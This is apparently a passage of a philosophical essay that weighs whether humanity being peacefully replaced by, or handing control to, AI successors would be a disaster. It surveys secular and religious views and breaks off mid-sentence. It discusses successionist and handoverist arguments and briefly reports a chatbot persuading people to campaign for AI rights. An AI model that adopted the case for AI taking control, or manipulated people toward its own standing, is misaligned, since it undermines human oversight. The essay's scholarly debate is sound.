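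### Bostrom's case for existing people

Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covered the whole future of intelligent life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking to build superintelligent AI if only existing people count. The paper is useful here because it works out this person-affecting view in numbers, but it is not about peaceful replacement. The risk it covers is that the AI kills everyone, and Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" matters.

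He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If successful AI would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

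Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises Bostrom's argument as the claim that superintelligence is worth pursuing even at a non-zero chance of killing the species. This understates the argument, since the chance could be extremely high. But Bostrom does not recommend launching at 97 per cent if people could make the AI safer by waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes. Each further year lowers the risk by less, and under his formula it is best to stop waiting after about seven years, when the risk is down to roughly 10 per cent.

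In more elaborate versions of his model, the best strategy is usually to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also notes that in 2003 he reached a very different result from an impersonal point of view, finding that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to include the impersonal analysis too, but that it "might never get done".

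Bostrom's calculation does not count future births. If superintelligence let everyone now alive live for 1,400 years on average, his model would give the outcome the same value whether nobody ever had another child or the world was full of children, provided that the living were equally content. Without births, and with each person facing a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,400, the last of today's eight billion people would probably die more than 30,000 years from now.

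The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as arguing for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He speaks for himself as well as for future generations. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the existing people whom faster AI development is supposed to help.

Another problem is that averaging life expectancy across everybody can justify killing most of them. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Suppose launching the AI would certainly kill 96 per cent of people and give the remaining 4 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 56 years, which is more than 40, so the launch passes his simplest test, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable. A contractualist would let the people facing death object,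 and they would have an overwhelming case. Someone can therefore care only about existing people and still reject Bostrom's calculation.

Another criticism, which applies directly to peaceful replacement, is that a count of healthy years leaves out some preferences ordinary people have, such as wanting the world not to end. A commenter raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The person who replied agreed that people have such preferences and defended the person-affecting stance as one part of a more complicated moral view.

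If those preferences count, human extinction may harm people who are alive today, even if it happens centuries after their deaths. Suppose a woman spends her life restoring a forest, and a developer secretly arranges to clear it the day after she dies. Many people would say this is bad for her, although she never finds out. Others reply that nothing can be bad for someone who no longer exists. If the clearing is bad for her, and if many people alive now care deeply about humanity continuing, a peaceful replacement in 2500 could be bad for many of them.

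## Secular arguments that the end of humanity would be a disaster

Secular critics can accept that peaceful replacement would cut no life short and still think it would be a disaster. They appeal to loyalty towards our own kind, to our need for people to come after us, or to the value of humanity itself. Some also suspect that supporters of replacement hold their view because it makes them feel better.

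### Loyalty to our own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended taking humanity's side in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant, though we matter to ourselves and to one another. People can therefore give humans special treatment without believing that humans are the most important things in existence. It is enough that humans matter more *to them*, as one would expect.

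Critics say that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice, and that we should care about traits such as self-awareness and rationality, whoever has them. Williams asks why those traits should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value being human too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the critics are again relying on the cosmic point of view. He adds that we treat being human as a reason all the time, as when we send help to people in a burning building without asking how rational they are.

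This shows that we may start from a human point of view, but not what we should conclude from there. The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that having only a human point of view does not settle whether humans matter more than other species. Similarly, a person has only their own point of view but can still recognize that other people matter as much as they do.

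Sigal Samuel, who attended Faggella's symposium for Vox, uses an idea like Williams's against successionists. When they say that a more valuable species should take our place, she asks who it would be more valuable to. Value is "always value to someone", she writes, and we are valuable to ourselves. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks better minds would matter to the universe itself. It doesn't answer Shiller, because the successors he imagines would have happy lives that are valuable to them.

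In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes the replacement of humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Her argument does not depend on humans having more value, and she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans.

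She accepts that humans may change very gradually, as our ancestors did when they evolved from apes, with each generation coming from the last and no moment at which anyone was replaced. She contrasts this with an imagined history in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. If our extinction were almost certain anyway, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

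The llama story would be less disturbing if the chimps had agreed to it. If they had grown so fond of the llamas that they lost interest in having young, Panickssery could still find that sad, but it would be harder to say what anyone had done wrong.

She says her preference for humans is hardwired. One commenter on her essay replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and works hard to resist it. Another objected that hurting rivals undermines our other goals, whereas preferring humans need not. But preferring humans does undermine another goal for anyone who also wants as much happiness as possible, in whatever kind of mind.

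### Whether a species is more like a family or a race

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, calls this sort of loyalty speciesism, the word Page reportedly used against Musk. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and Singer thinks it resembles racism.

Williams imagined aliens, wiser and fairer than we are, who concluded that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post about animal experiments. He also warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), a defence of Williams, includes Singer's reply, which would be that he is on the side that does what is right and rejects any other answer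 as tribal instinct. Julian Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence Shiller borrowed, wrote that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

Singer's answer assumes that we can work out what is right without first taking a side. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who did this would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take on everyone's happiness as well, but Grau doubts that this would be much consolation. But we can compare two futures without feeling everything in them at once, just as a finance minister can set a fair tax without feeling every taxpayer's hardship.

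Williams thought that siding with humans differs from racism because racists who try to justify themselves usually make false claims about other people's intelligence or character, while people who favour humans seldom offer any further reason. Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could admit that other races are just as clever and good yet prefer his own, and we would still condemn him. Williams himself accepted that the difference did not prove there was nothing wrong with his preference.

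Williams's second reason was that other animals cannot argue with us, so the only question is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thought this way about people of other races would already be prejudiced. This reason would not apply to digital minds that could ask us to justify ourselves. Williams more or less accepted this, writing that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

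Savulescu also thinks species membership is too arbitrary to matter. He argues that if half the human population turned out to be made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter. In his view, loyalty to humanity relies on the everyday idea of a kind to which we belong, and our silicon neighbours would belong to it too. That is a good defence of Williams, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use Williams against replacement, because digital minds that had lived among us for generations might also come to belong to that kind.

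Loyalty to a species can resemble loyalty to a family, but how closely depends on what people do out of that loyalty. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter without thinking her daughter better than other children, but she may not steal a stranger's dinner to give her daughter a second one. Similarly, people who keep having children and decline to build digital successors favour their own kind without taking anything from anyone. People who made existing digital minds miserable for human convenience would be acting much more like racists. The comparison with family therefore works best before the successors exist. Once they do, it still gives us a reason to care about our own survival, but it doesn't justify ignoring theirs.

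### People to come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that you will live a long and normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after you die. He argues that knowing this would spoil much of your life. For example, a cancer researcher may not expect a cure for decades, so her work seems to lose its point if nobody will be alive to need one.

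The asteroid would also kill everyone you love who outlived you, so grief for them might explain your dismay. Scheffler rules out this explanation with a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. This resembles the dying-out case, except that people have not chosen it and no digital minds will follow them. Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair. If he is right, we depend on the existence of people we will never meet, in some ways more than on our own survival, since most of us live fairly cheerfully knowing that we will die.

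Trisel pointed out that many goals don't depend on there being future generations. Scheffler thinks we rely on future generations for more than particular goals, because we understand a human life as having a place in a "chain of lives and generations". People learn what it is to be young, to marry or to grow old partly from those who went before them, and expect others to follow.

Everyone already knows that humanity will end one day. Scheffler himself discusses the scene in *Annie Hall* in which the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart, and we laugh at him. In a reply published in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, Susan Wolf asks why extinction soon should drain our lives of value if extinction later does not. The timing matters to a cancer researcher, because her cure might take thirty years to develop but not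 five billion. It matters much less to a nurse whose patients need her tonight. Scheffler seems right that people would lose something important if extinction were near, but he may exaggerate how much of life would lose its value.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts Scheffler's argument and turns it into a case for digital successors:

1. The people who live on after us, whom Danaher calls our "collective afterlife", give our present lives much of their meaning.
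2. We have reason to make it more likely that there will be such an afterlife.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely to provide one than biological children are, because we could protect them from disease and infirmity.
4. Therefore, we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Shiller wanted successors because their lives would be good for them, but Danaher wants them for what they would do for us. He does not claim we have an overriding duty to create them. He thinks they need not have human genes, but they must perceive the world much as we do and share enough of our values to care about similar things. One of his models is Lal, the daughter the android Data builds in *Star Trek*.

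Such offspring could read our novels and continue our physics. But Danaher gives a cure for cancer as an example of work that would lose some of its meaning if nobody later needed it, and offspring immune to human diseases would not need it. They might also have little use for what we know about teaching small children, since Danaher does not require them to grow up.

A couple who hope for grandchildren want something more specific than the existence of human-like beings. Danaher says that a bond like the one between parent and child might be an advantage, though perhaps not a requirement, but for many people it would be what matters most. His argument will be more satisfying to people who want future readers than to those who want a family.

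It also gives us no reason to stop having children. Suppose that humans have an 80 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, that artificial offspring have a 90 per cent chance, and that whatever destroyed one group would not affect the other. The chance that at least one group survives is then 98 per cent, but it would fall to 90 per cent if we let humanity die out. Anyone who wants a secure afterlife should therefore want both groups to exist.

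### Keeping what is already valuable

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. To support this view, he distinguishes preserving a valuable thing from making as much of it as possible. Someone who values friendship looks after her friends without trying to make as many as she can. Similarly, Frick thinks we have reason to ensure that humanity survives but no duty to fill the universe with people. He can therefore say that extinction would be terrible without agreeing with Beard and Kaczmarek that possible people have claims to be born.

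Frick attributes humanity's value to capacities such as language, moral thought, art and science, but a digital civilisation might have all of them. He could reply that gaining one valuable thing does not cancel the loss of another. If French died out and people began speaking a new language with better poetry, we would still have lost something we had reason to keep.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the fullest defence of this attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Cohen held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. A collector who burned each painting as soon as he could get a slightly finer one would care about the quality of his collection, but not really about any of the paintings. Cohen was a socialist and did not want to conserve injustice. He also accepted that a large enough improvement could justify losing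 something valuable.

In the worked example based on Shiller's argument, human lives score 60 points and artificial lives score 90. Giving human lives a 20 per cent bonus for being part of something that already exists would raise their score only to 72. The bonus would have to exceed 50 per cent to change the result, and Cohen's argument does not establish whether the right bonus is 5 per cent or 500 per cent.

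Humanity is also harder to preserve than a painting. A painting will last for centuries if people keep it dry and leave it alone, but humanity lasts only if people have and raise children. All Souls similarly needs new fellows. If nobody wanted to join, the college's end would be sad, but its value would not oblige anyone to apply. Humanity's value may likewise be a good reason to make parenthood easier and more attractive, but Frick and Cohen can more easily call voluntary extinction a great loss than a wrong.

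### Successionism as a comfort

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people come to welcome replacement. He thinks the view is false and dangerous, but he tries to explain its spread without relying on that. His explanation goes roughly like this:

1. Most people who work on making AI more powerful know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe. They carry on, but they also want to think of themselves as good.
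2. These beliefs clash, which is uncomfortable. On one theory of the mind, the brain constantly predicts the world and tries to reduce its errors, and two beliefs that make contradictory predictions produce an error that it needs to remove.
3. People share ideas and combine old ones in new ways. They tend to remember and repeat those that relieve the discomfort, without anyone planning it.
4. The most soothing idea would make the builders heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise that the future will be good.
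5. Successionism does all of this. If AI is our worthy child and is bound to inherit the world, the people building it are more like midwives than a danger to the public.

Kulveit thinks other things add to the pressure, including sadness about becoming obsolete and the habit of assuming that new technology makes life better. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as more powerful systems approach. Researchers could test part of this by asking people about succession before and after they join an AI company.

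But builders can comfort themselves more easily by believing that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI first. Kulveit mentions both beliefs and says successionism is a less common outcome. His mechanism explains why builders would want *some* comforting belief, but not why a few of them choose successionism. It also fits Shiller poorly, since he is a philosopher who made his case in a bioethics journal.

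A commenter replied that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Attachment to humanity is just as easy to explain away. The thought that machines might surpass us is painful, so we take comfort in believing that nothing could replace us, and defending humanity lets people see themselves as heroes. Evolution would also have favoured creatures that cared about their own kind, whether or not their kind deserved it. Kulveit answered that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of what the ideology is. If so, such explanations would weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, and we cannot use them to tell which are true.

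The two explanations weaken the successionists' view more than Panickssery's. Panickssery acknowledges that biology gave her a preference for humans, and she does not present it as a fact about the universe. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her son has no reason to love him less. Successionists who say that the future will be better without us are making a claim that could be false, and if they would have believed it whether or not it was true, they should be less confident in it. The same applies to Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

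Some of Kulveit's other objections don't depend on anyone's motives. He accuses successionists of defending the claim that *some* succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if it showed that the kind we are likely to get would be good. He also points out that versions of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to campaign for AI rights, probably without any great advance in moral philosophy. If AI systems become even more persuasive, people's agreement that they deserve the future will be weak evidence that they do.

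### When humans survive as a minority

Humans survive in the minority case, so an argument against extinction may not count against it, but loyalty to humanity still can. Williams imagined kind and reasonable aliens who had found that they needed to run the societies around them, and that too much self-assertion by one species caused trouble. They would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He thought people could resist under the banner "Defend humanity", even though the aliens meant well and nobody was going to die.

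If the digital majority left people alone, Williams's example would not apply, but Panickssery would probably still object. She wants our descendants to spread over the planets, even if that takes longer and produces less total welfare. One commenter on her essay suggested a compromise in which people with ordinary values get everything within a billion light years and people with more cosmic ambitions get the rest. Humans could then be a tiny minority and still have more room than they could ever use. Another commenter replied that ordinary people would not want to risk everything they care about for somebody else's utopia.

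Scheffler's argument gives little reason to condemn the minority case, because new generations of humans would still sing the old songs and look after the old buildings. The cancer researcher might still find her work pointless if digital minds were certain to find the cure first, but she would be upset about being outdone, since there would still be people to help.

Frick's argument gives no reason to condemn it either, as long as the group is large enough to last, because valuing humanity does not require making it as big as possible. But if self-government is one of the valuable things we already have, Cohen would count its disappearance as a loss even if wiser minds governed better. Kulveit's account of successionism gives no reason to condemn any outcome, because it is about why people hold a belief, not what would happen if they got their way. He does say that humans value their own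 agency and relevance, and they could lose most of both without anyone dying. But he would need one of the other arguments to call that a disaster.

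## What religious doctrines of human uniqueness say about AI successors

Williams and Frick defended humanity without mentioning God. Many believers think humans matter because of how God made us or what God asked us to do, and a cleverer machine would not change either. Religious authorities have said a good deal about AI in recent years, mostly about work, weapons, deception and worship, but very little about whether humans may die out and leave the world to digital minds. The implications for the dying-out and minority cases are therefore mostly inferences from older doctrines.

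### Catholic teaching on body and soul

According to the Book of Genesis, God created humans in his own image. Catholics take this to mean that everyone has a dignity that does not depend on what they can do. *Antiqua et Nova* (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, 2025), a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved, applies this to unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering. A man in a coma would fail most of Faggella's tests for a worthy successor, but on this view he has the same dignity as a physicist. So even if digital minds were proven to be cleverer or happier than us, that would not give them a better claim to the world.

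Catholics also believe that body and soul form a single nature, so a person is not a soul that happens to live in a body. *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts this with AI, which has no body and imitates some of the products of human thought, and calls AI "a tool, not a person". A footnote adds that even if an artificial general intelligence appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". If that is right, replacing humans with such machines would leave a world without persons.

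The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) comes closer to the subject of replacement. The commission advises the Vatican, and Leo XIV approved the document's publication. It accepts that people naturally long to go beyond their limits, and borrows Dante's word for this, *transumanar*. But Dante gets beyond the human through God's grace, and the commission denies that people can resolve the tension between their limits and their longing by any "substitution or suppression of the human". The Xaverian Missionaries' *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* page quotes a later line saying that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ has not already integrated. This is an objection to looking to technology for salvation, so it need not apply to a couple who simply do not want children.

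Leo XIV has since made AI the subject of an encyclical, a papal letter with more authority than either document. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers. Its stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", which could cover jobs and weapons as well as extinction.

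The Church honours priests, monks and nuns who have no children, so it cannot think that each person must reproduce. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that everyone has to eat, but that the duty to have children belongs to humanity as a whole, so some people may abstain as long as others do not. On this view, humanity would fail in its duty if everybody stopped having children, though it would be hard to blame any particular couple.

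In the minority case, humanity would fulfil it. Catholics could still object to the loss of influence, since the commission quotes Paul VI's claim that people are truly human only if they are "the architects of their own progress". Paul VI was writing about economic development in 1967, so applying his claim to AI is also an inference, but people who ran their own towns while machines decided everything else would have little control over their own progress.

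The claim that no machine could ever be more than a tool is harder to defend than the doctrine of human dignity. In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing considered the objection that machines could not think because God gives souls only to humans. He replied that this seemed to limit God's power, and that building a thinking machine might be like having a child, with people providing a home for a soul that God created. Catholics already believe that parents do not make their children's souls. They can say that God has given no sign of wanting to put souls in computers, but this weaker claim leaves open the possibility that God could.

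### Protestant statements

In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. It has twelve articles (Christianity Today, 2019), and nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it (Biblical Recorder). The signatories affirm that each human being has "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency, distinct from all creation". They also say that no one should use technology to take over the stewardship of the world that God gave to humanity alone. That seems to rule out the minority case, in which digital minds manage nearly everything, although the signatories did not discuss it.

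The Christian Post quotes the statement's promise that "nothing will ever supplant the image of God in which human beings are created". This could be a prediction that God will never let humans die out and leave AI in charge, in which case Christians have little reason to worry about replacement. It could also mean that no machine will ever have the same standing before God as a human, which would remain true even if there were no humans left. Christians would then have good reason to worry, because the world would have lost the only creatures on it that bear God's image.

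The document represents only its signatories' views. RealClearReligion's *Evangelicals Take On Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that an evangelical AI scientist found it "disappointing". The Southern Baptists' annual meeting has since passed resolutions, which express the delegates' views but do not bind local churches. In 2023 the delegates asked governments and companies to develop AI in a way that upholds humanity's unique place as the crown of God's creation. Their 2025 resolution on marriage and the family was not about AI, but it is more relevant to the case in which humans die out, because in it the delegates criticised people who choose to remain childless and linked that choice to falling birth rates.

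*Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement whose preface calls it a contribution to the church's reflection and not a final word, denies that history follows "an impersonal technological inevitability". This contradicts technologists who say that AI is bound to inherit the world. The statement also denies that any law or custom could make a machine a person. It calls the hope of gaining immortality by uploading minds a "parody of the gospel", since Christians expect God to raise their bodies. By this reasoning, merging with machines to escape death would be wrong, but the objection has less force against someone who replaces a failing organ with a machine and still expects to die.

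### Jewish law and the golem

Jewish law gives a direct reason against dying out. In Genesis, God's first command to humans is to be fruitful and multiply, and the Mishnah, a collection of laws from about 200 CE, requires a man to have at least two children. The rabbis also cite Isaiah, who says that God did not create the Earth to be empty but formed it to be inhabited. Because the command is addressed to humans, creating digital minds would probably not fulfil it, even if they inhabited the Earth in some sense.

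In the Talmud, the rabbi Ben Azzai says that anyone who does not have children is like someone who sheds blood and diminishes the divine image. His colleagues point out that he has none himself. He answers that he is in love with studying the Torah, and that other people can keep the world going. His excuse, like Aquinas's defence of monks, depends on there being other people to do so.

The golem, an artificial man, is the obvious precedent for beings that humans make. *Image and Artifact* notes that the famous golem that protected the Jews of Prague is largely a literary creation of the nineteenth century. The Talmud has a much older story, in which the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men needed for public prayer,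 and decided that it could not. He reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed a being that could be counted, and that destroying it was not murder because it had not been born of a woman.

The two rabbis were not thinking of computers, but their reasons lead to different conclusions about them. If Zeira's man failed because he could not speak, chatbots would pass, since they have been able to converse for years. But no digital mind, however kind or intelligent, could meet a requirement to be born of a woman.

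The minority case may trouble Jews less than it troubles people who are used to governing. In Deuteronomy, Moses tells the Israelites that God did not choose them for their numbers, since they were the fewest of all peoples, and Jews have spent most of their history as a small group under governments run by others. That history also shows how much a minority depends on the majority's goodwill. Jews could accept being few and still insist on the freedom to raise their children and keep their law.

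### Stewardship in Islam

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place on Earth a *khalifa*, a word Muslims today often translate as steward or deputy. The angels object that humans will cause corruption and shed blood, while they themselves praise God. God rejects their objection, answering that he knows what they do not. Some successionists make a very similar complaint, that humans are too violent to deserve the planet when better minds are available.

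Soon afterwards God orders the angels to bow to Adam. Iblis, the devil, refuses because God made him from fire and Adam only from clay. A Muslim could see the same mistake in the claim that silicon is a better material for minds than carbon. But the story would also count against a human who despised a digital mind just for what it is made of.

*Khalifa* can also mean successor. Some early commentators reported that humans replaced the jinn, intelligent beings made of fire, after the jinn had filled the Earth with bloodshed. The Qur'an warns more than once that God could do away with humans and bring a new creation. So Islam teaches that humans hold the Earth on trust, not by permanent right. A steward may not give away what belongs to someone else, even to a more capable successor.

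This suggests that the minority case would be a failure of stewardship if humans gave up their role, and perhaps only a misfortune if they lost it. The dying-out case is less clear. Islamic tradition strongly encourages marriage and children, but most classical jurists allowed couples to avoid conception, so a generation could die out without any couple doing anything those jurists forbade.

In 2023, some Muslim and Jewish leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020. The Rome Call says that AI should serve and protect human beings. Religious leaders from several Asian traditions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. But AI could serve people well even as they peacefully died out, so the signatures do not settle what these leaders would think of a voluntary extinction.

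### Rebirth in Buddhism and Hinduism

Buddhists and Hindus have less reason to distinguish sharply between humans and other beings. Both traditions teach that a being can live as a human in one life and as an animal or a god in another. Most Hindu schools hold that an eternal self passes between these bodies, and the *Bhagavad Gita* says that the wise see a priest, a cow, an elephant and a dog as equal. Buddhists deny that such a self exists but believe that a stream of consciousness continues from life to life. On either view, a digital mind that could feel would deserve compassion.

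In a conversation with scientists published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama said that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. He joked that a scientist who had spent his whole life with computers might be reborn in one. His remarks show that a leading Buddhist saw no reason in principle why a computer could not house a mind, though he was answering a hypothetical question in good humour and not giving a Buddhist ruling on AI.

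If he is right, then after humans died out, beings who would have been reborn as humans might be reborn as digital minds. Human extinction would then look more like a change in the form these beings take than like their end. If computers cannot feel, these beings would have to be reborn as animals or in other realms, and the digital civilisation would be no use to them.

But Buddhists value some kinds of life more than others. A well-known image compares the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once every hundred years, will put its head through a ring floating on the ocean. They consider human life precious because it has enough suffering to make people seek awakening and enough freedom to let them find it. The gods of Buddhist cosmology have long and delightful lives, and are often too comfortable to seek awakening. The same might be true of Shiller's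 happy successors. A Buddhist could grant that their lives would be more pleasant than ours and still think that replacing humans with them would be a great loss. Designers might respond by making successors that could meditate and be dissatisfied.

Hindus also have reasons to want human descendants in particular. An old Vedic teaching holds that a man is born with debts to the sages, the gods and his ancestors, and repays his ancestors by having children. Descendants make offerings for the dead, and in the *Gita* the warrior Arjuna fears that his ancestors will fall if nobody is left to make them. Enough families could survive to perform these rites if humans became a minority, but if humans died out, the rites would end unless digital minds could inherit the duty.

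### Religious thinkers who are friendlier to successors

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, thought that evolution was drawing the universe towards God. Matter had produced life, life had produced thought, and human minds were now forming what he called the noosphere, a single layer of thought around the planet. He expected it to converge on the Omega Point, where minds would unite in God. In 1962 the Vatican warned that his works contained ambiguities and serious errors.

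Teilhard's story resembles the technologists' argument from cosmic evolution but ends differently. He insisted that true union makes individuals more fully themselves, so he expected people to be united in the Omega Point, not superseded. A machine civilisation that had left us behind would fit that vision poorly, though a merger that preserved everyone might come closer.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, also wants people to become more than human. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that humans are children of God who can become like him. The association, which is independent of the church, believes God has provided science and technology as some of the means for this. Its members hope technology will even help resurrect the dead. These beliefs commit them to a future in which humans are transformed, but give them no reason to accept one in which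 humans die and something else replaces them.

Latter-day Saint teaching counts more strongly against humanity dying out than most religious teachings do. Latter-day Saints believe that every person lived as a spirit before birth and came to Earth to receive a body. If births stopped while spirits were still waiting, those spirits would miss something they needed. On this view, people who have not been born already exist, so Narveson's point that an unconceived child is deprived of nothing would not apply to them.

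*Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (Wendland, 2022), a talk to a German Catholic gathering, describes Way of the Future, the church of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars. Its members were to build an AI, worship it, and let it know who had made it, in the hope of some favour in return. According to Wendland, the church closed after five years and gave away its remaining money. Levandowski announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. He had told *Wired* in 2017 that he wanted control of the planet to pass peacefully to AI, and hoped that it would look after us as beloved elders. He therefore expected humans to survive, as in the minority or handover case.

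*Antiqua et Nova* says that substituting an artefact for God is idolatry, and argues that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, since humans made it. That seems a fair description of a church whose members planned to remind their AI god of what it owed.

There is some evidence that ordinary believers share their leaders' caution about remaking humans. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that highly religious Americans were more likely than others to say putting chips in healthy people's brains to improve their thinking would be meddling with nature. The question was about enhancing humans, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what believers think about treating an AI as a person.

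### Whether the objection is to the end or to who brings it about

Several of these traditions expect human history to end anyway. Christians await the return of Christ, Muslims the Last Day, and many Jews the age of the Messiah and the resurrection of the dead. Buddhists and Hindus describe worlds that perish and form again over immense periods. These believers therefore cannot object to replacement solely on the grounds that there would be a last human generation on Earth.

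Believers might object that the decision to end humanity belongs to God. Everyone expects to die, but that does not permit a doctor to choose the day. This objection is strong against Shiller's plan to engineer our extinction, because humans would be making the decision deliberately. It is weaker against an unplanned decline in which each couple made an ordinary choice about their own family. A believer could even ask whether God was ending history through those choices. *Image and Artifact* affirms that God governs the rise and use of every technology, and if so, he presumably governs birth rates too.

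Augustine's *On the Good of Marriage*, written around 401, answers the complaint that the human race would cease to exist if everyone gave up sex. Augustine wished everyone would, if they did so out of love and sincere faith, because the City of God would fill up sooner and the end of the world would come faster. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that required celibacy, lived by a similar ideal and have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. Augustine's view is hard to reconcile with Aquinas's on what would happen if everyone were celibate like monks, so Christian tradition does not condemn every voluntary extinction.

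Augustine's argument makes the reasons for childlessness matter, because his last generation would have forgone having children for God, not because they preferred machines. He also assumed that history would end with the last humans, since it would have served its purpose. If humans died out and left digital minds behind, history would go on without them as the digital minds built cities and settled planets. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all expect a different end, in which the dead rise and humans are present for what comes next.

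Even believers who are sure the end is near have reasons to keep the world going. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, anyone holding a palm shoot when the Last Hour arrives should plant it if they can. Rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai reportedly gave similar advice, that anyone holding a sapling when they hear the Messiah has come should plant it first and then go out to greet him.

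## Handing control to AI while humans live on

In the handover case there is no last generation, and what people give up is the final say over where their civilisation goes.

Scott Alexander, who would accept AI successors only on certain conditions, argued in October 2026 that critics confuse handoverism with successionism. He defines successionism as the view that AIs should take over, killing humans or trampling on their interests, and calls it very bad. He finds handoverism plausible because it still puts human interests first, and he complains that critics treat him as an ally of people who want humanity gone.

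Alexander's distinction between handoverists and successionists is sound, but his definition of successionism leaves a gap. Shiller ruled out forcing extinction on anyone, so he would not count as a successionist under that definition, but he is not a handoverist either. The two camps would also respond differently if they learned that AI rule made people miserable. A handoverist would have to stop supporting it, whereas a successionist could accept the misery for the sake of the successors.

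### The state as a service

Alexander thinks AI government sounds sinister mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and therefore believe one of their own must lead it. On the liberal view, as he describes it, the state provides services such as coordination, public order and redistribution so that people can pursue their own goals. He argues that nobody minds automating a service. Cities would eventually use robots to collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he would apply the same reasoning to legislators. He also asks why the president, whom politicians like to call a public servant, should be the only servant exempt from automation.

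The comparison works for much of what governments do. Few people care whether a person or a program processes their passport application. But rubbish collectors do not decide what counts as rubbish. Legislators decide how much the young should pay to support the old, and people disagree about that because they want different things, not because the service is poor. A customer can also change supplier. Whether citizens could do so depends on which of Alexander's five proposals they adopted. Michael Parekh's *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (2026), a newsletter on who supports the idea, names them in order from weakest to strongest:

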